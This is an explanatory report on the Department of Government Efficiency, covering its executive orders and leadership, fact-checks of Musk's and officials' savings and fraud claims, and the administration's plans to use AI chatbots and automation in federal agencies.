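# The case made by Elon Musk, DOGE and the Trump administration for using AI to cut and automate the US government

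## What was DOGE, and what was it set up to do?

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a temporary White House initiative. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and it reached its scheduled end on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, it was never a cabinet department, which only Congress can create. Its public face was Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. Its staff, many of them recruited from the technology industry, went into agencies across the government to cut spending, jobs and regulations. Musk, DOGE staff and administration officials argued that AI could help with all of this.

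### The plan of November 2024

Trump announced DOGE on 12 November 2024, a week after he won the election. He chose Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, a former biotech entrepreneur who had run against him for the Republican nomination, to lead it. Fortune (2024) reported that their job was to dismantle bureaucracy, cut regulations and wasteful spending, and restructure agencies. Eight days later the two men published their plan in *The Wall Street Journal*.

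In *The DOGE Plan to Reform Government*, Musk and Ramaswamy argued that most legal edicts are rules issued by "unelected bureaucrats" rather than laws enacted by Congress, with tens of thousands of rules issued each year. They wrote that civil servants who think nobody can fire them also make most decisions about enforcement and discretionary spending. They called this "antidemocratic" and promised to cut regulations, staff and spending.

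Fox Business' *Musk and Ramaswamy lay out DOGE vision in WSJ op-ed* quotes at length from the op-ed, which linked the three aims in sequence. Legal experts inside the agencies would compare existing regulations with two recent Supreme Court decisions and list the rules that went beyond what Congress had authorized. Trump would pause enforcement of those rules and start repealing them. Agencies with fewer rules would need fewer people, so the cut in staff should be "at least proportionate" to the number of rules struck down. Further savings would come from cutting spending that Congress had not authorized or that went to purposes Congress never intended.

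The argument is weak where it moves from cutting rules to cutting staff. An agency that runs hospitals or pays pensions employs most of its people for work that would remain whatever rules were repealed. The two men justified the job cuts by the repeal of rules and did not argue that machines would take over the jobs. Officials made that argument only later.

Under the plan, the lawyers would work "aided by advanced technology". Stars and Stripes' *Musk, Ramaswamy vow ‘mass head-count reductions’ in US government* (2024) called this a potential reference to artificial intelligence, while Chemnick (2024), in *Robots and a ‘grizzly bear’*, treated it as a clear commitment to use AI. On the wording alone, the cautious reading is better, since the phrase could also describe an ordinary search program. DOGE did later build an AI tool for this job, SweetREX, which recommended regulations to keep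 or delete.

### Executive Order 14158

Musk and Ramaswamy had said they would serve as "outside volunteers, not federal officials or employees". Trump instead put DOGE inside the White House by taking over an existing office, under his order *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025).

DOGE was to carry out the president's agenda "by modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a technology office created in 2014, as the US DOGE Service. He moved it out of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and placed it under an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff. He also created a second body inside it, the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization, with the same administrator and an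 18-month agenda.

The end date of 4 July 2026 applied only to the temporary organization. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted in *DOGE* (2026) that the US DOGE Service has no end date and that its staff could continue some of the same work after the temporary organization ended.

Each agency head had 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. The agency head chose the members in consultation with the DOGE administrator. The team lead advised the agency head, so on paper the team had no authority to give orders.

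The operative part of the order was about software and data. The administrator was to start a Software Modernization Initiative to improve government systems and make them work together across agencies. Agency heads had to give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. Trump also set aside earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access, where he could change them directly. Acts of Congress protecting personal data stayed in force. This access mattered more than the rest of the order to anyone hoping to run AI over government records, because AI can only be used to find waste in data that its operators can reach.

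Yet the executive order establishing DOGE does not mention artificial intelligence, waste, fraud or layoffs. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Formally Establishes U.S. DOGE Service with IT Modernization Initiative* noted at the time that the order avoided any mention of government-wide cost-cutting, but predicted that access to agencies' IT and spending data would give DOGE ample opportunity to recommend savings.

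### From software to staff and spending

The wider task arrived in February 2025, in three orders that Trump signed within little more than two weeks.

The White House's 11 February order, *Implementing The President’s “Department of Government Efficiency” Workforce Optimization Initiative*, required agency heads to prepare "large-scale reductions in force", the formal procedure for laying off federal employees. They were to start with offices doing work that no statute requires. Agencies could hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement. If a DOGE team lead judged that a career vacancy should stay empty, the agency could not fill it unless the agency head overruled the lead.

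*Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory Initiative* (2025), an order Trump signed on 19 February, gave agency heads 60 days to review all their regulations in coordination with their DOGE team leads and list those that fell into any of seven classes. Some classes repeat the legal test from the op-ed, such as rules without clear authority in a statute. Others go well beyond it, covering rules whose costs outweigh their benefits, rules that harm the national interest by impeding innovation or energy production, and rules that place undue burdens on small business. Sorting rules into these broader classes takes policy judgment as well as a reading of the law, so it is harder to automate.

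On 26 February, Trump's order *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025) gave agency heads 30 days to review their existing contracts and grants with their DOGE team leads, and to end or change them where appropriate. They were to start with money going to educational institutions and foreign entities. The review covered discretionary spending and excluded the military, law enforcement and direct assistance to individuals, so it did not include large benefit programs such as Social Security.

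The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the contracts order promised "modern technology" to transform federal spending. The technology in the order itself is modest. Each agency was to build a central system that recorded every payment under a contract or grant, with a short written justification from the employee who approved it. None of the three February orders mentions AI. But reviewing all of an agency's grants in 30 days, or all of its regulations in 60, requires a great deal of reading, and the deadlines probably partly explain why DOGE staff turned to AI for it.

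Automation became part of the official program through guidance to agencies on carrying out the workforce order. *Guidance on Agency RIF and Reorganization Plans*, issued by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and the budget office (OMB), told agencies to adopt technology to "automate routine tasks" so that staff could concentrate on more valuable work. This was one of many instructions for planning layoffs, along with closing field offices and removing layers of management. Good Morning America's *White House formally instructs agencies to prepare for 'large-scale' layoffs and reorganization* linked the automation instruction to Musk's public statements.

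### Who held what authority

Musk had the most influence in DOGE but almost no formal power. On 17 February 2025, Joshua Fisher, the director of the White House Office of Administration, described Musk's job under penalty of perjury in a lawsuit that New Mexico and other states had brought against Musk. Fisher (2025), in *Declaration of Joshua Fisher*, stated that Musk was a senior adviser to the president with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". He was a special government employee, a temporary appointee who may work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year. He was not the DOGE administrator or an employee of the US DOGE Service.

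Two days later, according to GAO, Trump said in a speech that Musk led the whole DOGE effort. Both accounts could be true, since an adviser with the president's backing can lead people he has no legal authority to command. But the administration was defending a lawsuit over Musk's role, so it had good reason to describe that role as small. Reporting on how DOGE worked fits Trump's account better. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026), Musk's closest associates arrived at agencies with little or no warning and overruled career staff and even Trump's own officials.

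Amy Gleason formally controlled the US DOGE Service as its acting administrator from 18 February 2025. Steve Davis, a longtime executive in Musk's companies, was only a senior adviser there, but GAO found that he exercised authority over hiring before Gleason took office. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, told Congress in June 2025 that Davis had led the service. Vought was the only DOGE leader with a Senate-confirmed office, and the February orders gave him defined duties on staffing plans, regulations and agency reorganization.

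Unlike Musk, whose promises committed no agency to anything, Thomas Shedd ran a government technology unit. A mechanical engineer, he had spent eight years at Tesla writing software for vehicle and battery factories. In January 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, contracts and shared technology, made him director of its Technology Transformation Services (TTS), which builds software for other agencies. GSA (2025) announced at the same time that he would be deputy commissioner of its purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, under Josh Gruenbaum, who said he looked forward to "aligning closely with DOGE". By March Shedd was also in charge of technology at the Labor Department, according to Nextgov's *TTS director tapped to serve as Labor CIO* (2025). So when he told his staff about an "AI-first strategy", in a meeting described in WIRED's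 *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*, he was talking about work he could assign.

The rest of the staff are hard to count. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026, at least 27 of them special government employees. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out members of agency teams who never had a White House post, the White House would not supply personnel records, and ten agencies did not answer GAO's questions in time. DOGE staff were supposed to advise agency heads, who would make the decisions. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) describes an addendum to the Environmental Protection Agency's agreement with DOGE that stressed "for the avoidance of doubt" that DOGE employees there reported to the agency's administrator. Career employees elsewhere told reporters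 that they did not know who was in charge.

### From launch to expiry

- **12 November 2024:** Trump announces DOGE, with Musk and Ramaswamy as its leaders.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14158. A White House spokesperson says the same day that Ramaswamy is leaving, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- **11 to 26 February 2025:** Trump signs the orders on the workforce, regulations, and contracts and grants.
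- **30 May 2025:** Musk and Trump hold a farewell news conference in the Oval Office as Musk's 130 days run out. Davis leaves the same month.
- **23 November 2025:** Reuters reports that DOGE has disbanded, eight months early.
- **4 July 2026:** The temporary organization reaches its end date.

The November 2025 report, Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025), rested on a remark by Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, who said "That doesn't exist" when asked about DOGE's status. He then qualified this on X, writing that DOGE might have no centralized leadership but that its principles were "alive and well". As far as outsiders can tell, DOGE lost its central direction in 2025, but many of its people stayed in government. A Washington Post analysis of court records and government documents, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July 2026, counted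 nearly two dozen people still in government whom DOGE had hired or vetted, including the Pentagon's chief data officer. Shedd had left TTS by then. In February 2026, GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services* announced that he would become a senior adviser for fraud prevention.

The week DOGE formally expired, Vought told a congressional hearing that the administration had no plans for a closing report, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). There is therefore no official final account of what DOGE did or how much it saved against Musk's early target of $2 trillion. The administration also asked a federal court to dismiss a case about DOGE's access to Social Security data, arguing that DOGE would soon cease to exist. Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander refused on 26 June 2026, comparing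 DOGE to a company that goes out of business but remains answerable for what it did while it was open.

### Three claims about AI

Musk and the officials around him made three separate claims for AI, and they often ran them together.

One claim is that AI can find waste. A program can search an agency's payment records and flag any payment that looks like a duplicate or has no supporting documents. Whether the flag is right is a factual question that an auditor can usually answer by pulling the file.

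To show that AI can do employees' work, an agency would have to deliver the same service, at the same quality, with fewer people. An AI assistant that halves the time it takes to draft an email saves a few minutes, but that is not evidence that the agency can do without the person who sends it.

Another claim is that AI can identify the grants, contracts and rules that the government should end, which goes back to the op-ed's mention of lawyers using "advanced technology". The records alone cannot determine whether a research grant is worth its cost or a regulation goes further than its statute allows. Somebody has to choose a standard for judging that and write it into the AI's instructions. The agency head has the legal power to act on the result.

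## How did Musk and DOGE leaders argue that the government was wasting money?

Musk argued for DOGE at length in three public appearances in early 2025. On 13 February he spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. The next day he and Trump gave a joint interview to Sean Hannity of Fox News, and in March he and seven DOGE colleagues answered questions from Bret Baier on the same channel.

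Musk argued that the country would go bankrupt if it kept borrowing at its current rate, and that removing waste and fraud would halve the annual deficit without harming services. He said fraud survived because agencies' computers did not share records, and that civil servants who obstructed the president's attempts to fix this were defying the voters.

### Bankruptcy and bureaucracy

Musk told Sean Hannity that "a country is no different from an individual" and that both go bankrupt if they overspend (The American Presidency Project, *Interview With Sean Hannity of the Fox News Channel's "Sean Hannity Show"*, 2025). He warned that unless the government dealt with its $2 trillion deficit, debt payments would leave no money for Social Security or medical care.

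The US government is only loosely comparable to a household, because it borrows in dollars, which its own central bank can create. It is therefore unlikely to run out of money to pay its lenders. Later in the same interview, Musk described a more realistic danger, which is that heavy borrowing pushes up interest rates and inflation. That is a serious argument for a smaller deficit, whether or not there is fraud. Higher taxes would also shrink the deficit, and Trump told Hannity that he expected tariff income to help balance the budget.

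Musk told Hannity that Trump represents the people because they elected him, so if officials block his orders, Americans live in "a bureaucracy and not a democracy". As an example, he said the government had kept paying for migrants' hotels after Trump ordered it to stop. In Dubai, he spoke of the "rule of the bureaucracy" and called for the government to "delete entire agencies", according to the Associated Press report *Elon Musk calls for the U.S. to 'delete entire agencies'* (Gambrell, 2025).

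Musk claimed that 92% of voters in Washington, DC, had chosen Kamala Harris, and cited this as evidence that the bureaucracy opposed Trump. Her share was about 90%. Most federal employees live elsewhere, and a city's vote is weak evidence that officials disobey orders. The argument also leaves out Congress, which voters elect too. An official who keeps paying out money that Congress has appropriated may simply be following the law. When Baier raised Congress's role, Musk replied that the law already forbids spending money fraudulently or wastefully. That is a good answer about fraud, but it does not cover a program that Congress deliberately funded and Musk considered pointless.

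### The trillion-dollar target

Musk told Bret Baier that he wanted to cut the deficit from $2 trillion to $1 trillion by reducing federal spending from $7 trillion to $6 trillion, according to Rev's transcript *Musk and DOGE on Bret Baier*. He called this a 15% cut (one-seventh is slightly over 14%) and said it would not affect critical services. The $1 trillion cut was half of what he had first promised.

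Musk said DOGE's goal was to reduce waste and fraud by $4 billion a day, seven days a week, and that "so far, we are succeeding". He expected to finish most of the work within his 130 days in government.

It is unclear what the $4 billion measured. If DOGE found another $4 billion of savings each day, it would reach $520 billion after 130 days and $1 trillion after 250. Since $520 billion is just over half the target, "most of the work" would be barely accurate, and only if every saving recurred each year, because the deficit is an annual figure. Canceling a contract with $1 billion left to spend over five years, for example, lowers annual spending by only $200 million. If Musk meant that the government would spend $4 billion less every day of the year, the annual saving would be $1.46 trillion, well above his target.

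Tom Krause, a former technology company finance chief then working at the Treasury, told Baier that there was "$500 billion of fraud every year". The figure probably came from GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), which estimated that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. GAO ran a simulation under many different assumptions about fraud, including undetected fraud, and 90 percent of the resulting estimates fell within that range.

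Krause presented the upper part of this range as if it applied to every year. GAO used data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, which included the pandemic, and linked the upper end to periods of higher risk. It also warned that the estimate was not a prediction. OMB disagreed with the estimate altogether.

Even the top fraud estimate covers only about half of Musk's target. Improper payments, meaning payments that an agency either should not have made or made in the wrong amount, came to about $186 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026). Adding the two figures gives only about $707 billion, and that counts some money twice because some improper payments are fraud. Musk therefore needed at least $300 billion a year from a broader kind of waste, lawful spending that he thought was not worth the money.

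The examples given on television were much smaller. Hannity read out a list of foreign projects, including $20 million for a *Sesame Street* show in Iraq and $11 million to discourage the Vietnamese from burning trash. The six items he priced add up to $692 million, less than 0.1% of $1 trillion. The main example the DOGE team gave Baier was an online survey at the Interior Department. Musk said it cost almost $1 billion, and Steve Davis put it at $830 million. DOGE would have needed about 1,200 savings of $830 million every year to reach $1 trillion.

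Some of the other examples were not measured in money. Davis said the government had 4.6 million credit cards for about 2.4 million employees, and that DOGE had helped reduce the number to 4.3 million. Closing an unused card simplifies the accounts and removes an opportunity for theft, but it saves little by itself.

### Computers that "don't talk to each other"

Musk attributed fraud largely to the government's computer systems. In Dubai, he said the government ran on thousands of computers, many of them antiquated, that "don't talk to each other" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk wants to tear out entire federal agencies*). He told Baier that this was the biggest vulnerability for fraud and that reconciling the databases was "painful homework".

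Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker on the DOGE team, said fraudsters could get loans from the Small Business Administration with a child's Social Security number because the agency never checked applications against the date of birth held by the Social Security Administration. In one case, he said, the borrower was nine months old. Davis and Musk said the agency had lent over $300 million to people under 11 and another $300 million to people over 120.

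Comparing two lists of birth dates is an ordinary database task that does not require AI. When Baier asked whether the changes included AI, Musk said they would affect people "very positively" and ensure the solvency of the United States, but did not mention AI. He did not claim in either the Hannity or the Baier interview that AI would find waste. Gambrell reported that in Dubai Musk talked about AI as a possible danger and promoted Grok 3, his company's chatbot.

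### The 15 million people over 120

The best-known example of bad records came from Social Security. Davis told Baier that the system marked more than 15 million people over the age of 120 as alive, and Musk agreed with the figure. Davis called these people's Social Security numbers "clearly fraudulent" and said they could be used only for bad purposes.

The records did have this problem, and SSA's own auditors had reported it years earlier. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) counted 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier whose main record had no date of death. About 13.3 million of them were born in 1906 or earlier, so Davis's figure was somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

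A missing date of death does not mean that anyone is receiving money. The inspector general found that about 44,000 of the 18.9 million, or roughly one in 430, were receiving payments. Some of these recipients were probably alive, since the Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 people aged 100 or over lived in the country. Most of the others in the group had probably died decades ago, before electronic death reporting. About 98% of the group were receiving no payments and had reported no earnings in the past 50 years. Fortune (2025) reported that SSA has automatically stopped payments to anyone older than 115 since September 2015.

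In SSA's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025), Lee Dudek, the agency's acting head, thanked Trump for drawing attention to the records. But the agency also noted that the people in them "may not be receiving benefits".

The inspector general's audit still gives DOGE's defenders some support. SSA sends its death records to other agencies, which use them to avoid paying the dead, and the file omitted more than one in ten dead people. Musk correctly told Baier that another agency could check whether a person was alive, see no date of death, and pay unemployment or disability benefits to whoever was using the number. The inspector general found that the gaps hampered fraud prevention across the government. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported about $8.5 billion of earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or over. One number appeared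 on 405 wage reports. These reports are evidence that people used numbers that weren't theirs, but not that the government lost money, because the $8.5 billion was earnings and not federal benefits.

SSA had estimated that adding presumed deaths to the records would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million, and decided that the benefit was too small. DOGE had a reasonable case for overruling that decision, because matching records is a sound and established fraud control. The Treasury already ran a system called Do Not Pay that checked payments against death records, so Krause exaggerated when he told Baier that the Treasury had paid agencies' bills with "no verification". In February 2026 Trump signed the Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act, according to Manchester Times' *$186 billion in federal payment errors likely an undercount*. But none of this evidence suggests that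 payments to the dead come near the hundreds of billions of dollars that Musk needed.

### The 40% of phone calls

Aram Moghaddassi, a DOGE engineer, told Baier that people phone SSA every day to change the bank account that receives their benefits, and that "40% of the phone calls that they get are from fraudsters". Musk agreed.

SSA had published a different statistic two weeks earlier. About 40% of direct-deposit *fraud* involved somebody phoning the agency to change bank details, according to SSA's *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025). Moghaddassi appears to have turned this around. To see the difference, suppose that criminals redirect 1,000 people's benefits, 400 of them by phone, while the agency receives 100,000 calls about bank details. Phone calls then account for 40% of the fraud, but only 0.4% of the calls are fraudulent. (These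 numbers are invented.)

The true share of fraudulent calls is not public. Many news stories countered the 40% claim with a figure of less than 1%, from an internal SSA document that Nextgov obtained. In a check of 110,000 benefit claims, the agency found two that were very likely fraudulent and fewer than 1% with any potential for fraud. But Moghaddassi was talking about requests to change a bank account, so the check does not directly test what he said.

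*DOGE said 40% of the Social Security Administration's calls were 'fraudulent'* (Ivanova, 2025) gives a more relevant figure from the agency. Between 29 March and 26 April 2025, the agency's new tools flagged 20,000 Social Security numbers for which a phone request to change bank details had failed a security check. Honest callers can also fail a check, so a failure doesn't prove fraud. The agency said its fraud measures had avoided $19.9 million in losses. At that rate it would save about $250 million a year, which is worthwhile but is one four-thousandth of $1 trillion.

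The checks included an automatic hold on new claims, which delayed benefits "despite an extremely low risk of fraud", according to the internal document. In response to complaints about DOGE's work, Musk told both interviewers he had learned at PayPal that fraudsters complain first and loudest. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further and said the easiest way to find a fraudster was to stop payments and see who screamed. This method can't identify fraudsters, because a pensioner whose payment does not arrive will also complain.

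### What DOGE claimed to have saved

DOGE published the savings it claimed on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which it launched in February 2025 and last updated on 1 January 2026. The final total was about $215 billion. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, split this into $110 billion from ending contracts, grants and leases and $105 billion from other sources, including staff cuts and repealed rules.

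The $215 billion is about a fifth of Musk's $1 trillion. It also contradicts the pace he gave Baier. At $4 billion a day from 20 January, DOGE would have passed $215 billion in mid-March 2025, before the interview.

The best independent audit, GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), covers the $110 billion and found that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already ending when Trump created DOGE. Fortune (2026) reported that DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department technology contract that nobody had canceled. According to MeriTalk, GAO could not verify 96% of the claimed savings because DOGE had published too little information. DOGE officials did not respond to GAO's requests. Savings that GAO could not verify may still be real, so the audit does not provide a corrected total.

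An earlier, harsher analysis by Politico concluded that DOGE had saved less than 5% of what it claimed, according to an excerpt in The Jackpot's *Just how much has DOGE exaggerated its numbers?* Harrison Fields, a White House spokesman, responded that DOGE had produced "historic savings" and that agency purchasing officials had "rigorously scrubbed" all the numbers. DOGE also said on its site that the posted items were only a subset of its savings.

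Musk had defended DOGE's errors in advance, telling Hannity that nobody bats a thousand and that what mattered was fixing mistakes very fast. He also complained to Baier that critics never disputed any particular line on DOGE's list. GAO later disputed particular lines and, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, found that DOGE had left errors on the page uncorrected.

Treasury figures show that total federal spending rose from about $6.8 trillion in fiscal 2024, the last full year before DOGE, to about $7.0 trillion in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. That took it further from Musk's $6 trillion. DOGE may still have saved money, since spending might have risen faster without it.

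### Musk's later verdicts

Musk began to lower expectations before he left the government. At the Qatar Economic Forum in May 2025, he described DOGE as an adviser without power to enforce cuts. He blamed people in all three branches of government for DOGE falling short of his original $2 trillion goal, Fortune (2025) reported.

In December 2025 Musk told the podcast host Katie Miller, who had worked with him at DOGE, that DOGE had been "somewhat successful". He said it had stopped "zombie payments", which continue for no reason, worth $100 billion or perhaps $200 billion a year. The claim is hard to believe without an itemized list. The claimed savings from contracts, grants and leases on DOGE's Wall of Receipts totaled $110 billion, most of it unverified. Agencies' estimates of improper payments rose by $24 billion in fiscal 2025. That rise is weak evidence against Musk, because GAO attributed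 it partly to better reporting and noted that the total was lower than in most recent years.

By October 2026, Musk had given up on the argument that cutting spending could solve the national debt. "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there," he told his biographer Walter Isaacson in a podcast interview previewed by Axios (Allen, 2026: *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). He said that the only solution was "AI and robots", that almost nobody in authority wanted to reduce spending, and that he should have kept DOGE going for only a month or two.

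Musk's argument had shifted from finding bad payments to economic growth. If AI and robots greatly increase what the economy produces, tax revenue rises and the debt shrinks relative to national income, even if the government cuts nothing. He had touched on a similar idea in Dubai, saying that humanoid robots could make money meaningless (Saseendran, 2025, *Elon Musk asks US to ‘delete all agencies, mind its own business’*).

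By the figures in the Hannity interview, a $2 trillion deficit adds about 5.4% a year to a $37 trillion debt. National income, including inflation, must grow just as fast to stop the debt from growing relative to the economy. DOGE's plan would have halved the deficit, so growth of 2.7% would have been enough. Musk's later plan would not cut the deficit and relies on machines to supply the faster growth. It also relies on the government to tax the new income and not spend the revenue, which is doubtful if, as he told Isaacson, hardly anyone in power wants to spend less.

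## What did officials say AI would do for federal staff and agency work?

Musk hardly mentioned AI when he made the case for DOGE on television. Thomas Shedd was more specific about it in a meeting with his Technology Transformation Services (TTS) staff on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump created DOGE. Reporters obtained a recording, so his words are better documented than most of what DOGE's allies told employees.

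### Shedd's AI-first strategy

The phrase "AI-first strategy" comes from people who described the meeting to WIRED. They said Shedd attributed the strategy to Stephen Ehikian, GSA's acting administrator, and wanted GSA to operate like a "startup software company". Shedd also believed software could do much of the government's work, particularly in finance.

404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* quotes the recording at length. Shedd wanted to give every agency AI coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. He also wanted a central place to store government contracts "so we can run analysis" on them.

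Shedd took the staff cuts as given and expected technology to fill the gap afterwards. As the government shrank, he said, "a ton of programs" would still need to exist, and this was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation to come in full force". A company that automates a job would normally show that the machine works before it removes the worker. With the cuts made first, the programs would be left with fewer people to run them if the software came late or worked badly.

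Shedd also did not expect to study the work first. Zakrzewski and Siddiqui (2025), who covered the recording for The Washington Post, report him saying he would personally prefer to take six months to understand each department. But he said GSA and the wider government were in "extreme bankruptcy mode", and GSA was on track to lose $200 million that year. GSA can run a loss, because other agencies pay it rent and fees, but it is unclear how Shedd arrived at the figure. The comparison with a struggling startup is also limited, because an agency, unlike a startup, cannot drop a money-losing program that Congress requires.

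A TTS employee told 404 Media that AI-written code could introduce security holes into government systems, by accident or because an attacker had manipulated the AI. That was a reasonable worry about the coding tools of early 2025. The tools of late 2026 are far better, though agencies still need people or tests to check the code.

### Login.gov and the Privacy Act

Shedd's most contentious proposal was to link Login.gov, the account people use to sign in to many federal websites, to Social Security and other government systems that hold information about individuals. He pointed out that no such links existed, and he wanted the agencies to build secure ones that Login.gov could use to confirm people's identities and detect fraud.

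An employee objected in a written question that this was "an illegal task", because the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent. Shedd answered that users would give consent as they logged in. "If we hit a roadblock, then we hit a roadblock," he said, adding that the team should still push forward and see what it could do.

The Privacy Act allows an agency to share a person's records with that person's written consent, so a properly designed consent step could make an identity check lawful. That step would not cover the much larger project that WIRED's sources described, a central repository of data from across the government, because most people in it would never have agreed. The agencies would need to rely on one of the act's exceptions.

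### GSAi, the chatbot

The first AI tool GSA staff received under DOGE was a chatbot called GSAi. About 150 employees tried it in February 2025, and DOGE had extended it to about 1,500 by early March, according to *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). DOGE sped up the rollout, but the agency had been developing the chatbot for 18 months, beginning under President Biden, according to a GSA spokesperson cited in Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE*.

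GSAi worked much like ChatGPT and ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. An internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarize text and write code. The memo also told employees not to enter nonpublic federal information, including work products and internal emails. This precaution was sensible, but it ruled out using GSAi for much of the daily work of a contracting officer or budget analyst. One employee told WIRED that the chatbot was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers".

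GSA described the tool as unfinished. In a statement quoted in *Amid Job Cuts, DOGE Accelerates Rollout of AI Tool*, the agency said it was collecting feedback from staff and hoped to offer it to other agencies. The employee was judging models that were already modest by the standards of early 2025, so the verdict is weak evidence of what a chatbot could do for the same office in late 2026.

Even a good assistant would not have saved enough time to account for GSA's staff cuts. If each of the 1,500 users saved half an hour of an eight-hour day, together they would save 750 hours a day, the equivalent of about 94 full-time employees. Half an hour is a guess, and probably a generous one for this tool. GSA lost about 4,900 employees between December 2024 and January 2026.

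The 94 jobs also wouldn't disappear automatically. The saved time is spread over 1,500 people in different posts, and a manager can cut a post only if colleagues can take over the rest of its duties. The agency might also prefer to use the time to answer the public faster.

### Who promised to replace staff?

The most quoted statement of DOGE's aims came from an unnamed US official outside DOGE who was watching it closely. "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines," the official told The Washington Post in February 2025, as reported in *In chaotic Washington blitz, Elon Musk’s ultimate goal becomes clear* by Stein, Dwoskin and colleagues. The official may have been well placed to judge, but the statement is one observer's interpretation, not a DOGE policy.

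A person familiar with the situation also told Stein and colleagues that DOGE staff were telling GSA managers they planned to automate a majority of jobs there. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Shedd said on the recording. Tech Policy Press summarized Shedd as suggesting that coding agents could replace employees, but in the published quotations he is more careful and talks about automation after employees have left.

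A claim that AI could free up at least 70,000 full-time federal workers for other work came from outside the government. On 21 April 2025 Anthony Jancso, a startup founder who had recruited for DOGE before the inauguration, posted a job advertisement in an online group for former employees of the data company Palantir. WIRED's Haskins and Elliott reported in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* that he was hiring for a "DOGE orthogonal project" to put AI agents to work in federal agencies. He claimed to have found over 300 roles with almost fully standardized processes, "freeing up at least 70k FTEs" (full-time equivalents) "for higher-impact work over the next year".

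Jancso promised to move people to better work and did not say anyone would lose a job. Members of the group doubted him, and one replied that DOGE did not seem interested in finding higher-impact work for federal employees. In December 2024, Jancso had invited the same group to help "cut the federal budget by 1/3", which gives some support to that suspicion. It was also unclear whom the new recruits would work for, so the 70,000 figure, about 3% of the civilian workforce, was a founder's sales pitch and not a government target.

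Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Haskins and Elliott that agents could not do 70,000 people's jobs "unless you're using funny math". He argued that agents were unreliable, citing customer service agents that had invented company policies. This argument has weakened as agents have improved. He also argued that AI takes over tasks, not whole jobs. That argument is about how employers organize work, so improvements in agents affect it less. A federal employee who knew government contracting added that procedures differ widely between agencies. An agent that handles a form well at one agency may therefore need rebuilding for another.

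### The "what did you do last week" email

On 22 February 2025, OPM emailed federal employees and asked for about five bullet points on what they had accomplished that week. Musk wrote on X that he would treat silence as a resignation, though OPM later told agencies that replying was voluntary.

Three unnamed sources told NBC News that a large language model would read the replies and decide whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The email told employees not to send links or attachments. According to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, the sources said this was to make the replies suitable for the AI. Ordinary security concerns would also explain the instruction.

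Musk denied the report. According to Baio in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*, he wrote "No LLM needed here" and described the email as a check on whether the employee "had a pulse". NBC's sources were describing a plan, so they could have been right about what DOGE staff intended even if nobody carried it out, but the report is not evidence that AI selected anyone for dismissal.

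The plan would have been poor with any model. Five bullet points show how well someone describes a week's work. To judge whether the job is necessary, the reader would need to know what the law requires of the office and who else could do the work.

### What official policy promised

The administration's formal AI policy was milder than the talk around DOGE. On 3 April 2025, while Musk was still in government, OMB issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). In it, OMB told agencies to remove barriers to AI, appoint chief AI officers and publish AI strategies within 180 days. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's slow adoption of AI on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

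The memo's workforce section covers training existing staff, recruiting AI specialists and "assisting employees in applying AI to their work". The memo also requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose decisions could significantly affect people. Agencies must stop using such a system if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

In July 2025 the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) went further on access, recommending that agencies give language models, and training in them, to every employee whose work could benefit. That again promises help for staff, but the section on the Defense Department comes closer to replacing them. Once the department had successfully automated a workflow, it was to move that workflow permanently to AI as quickly as practicable. The plan does not specify what should happen to the people who used to do the work.

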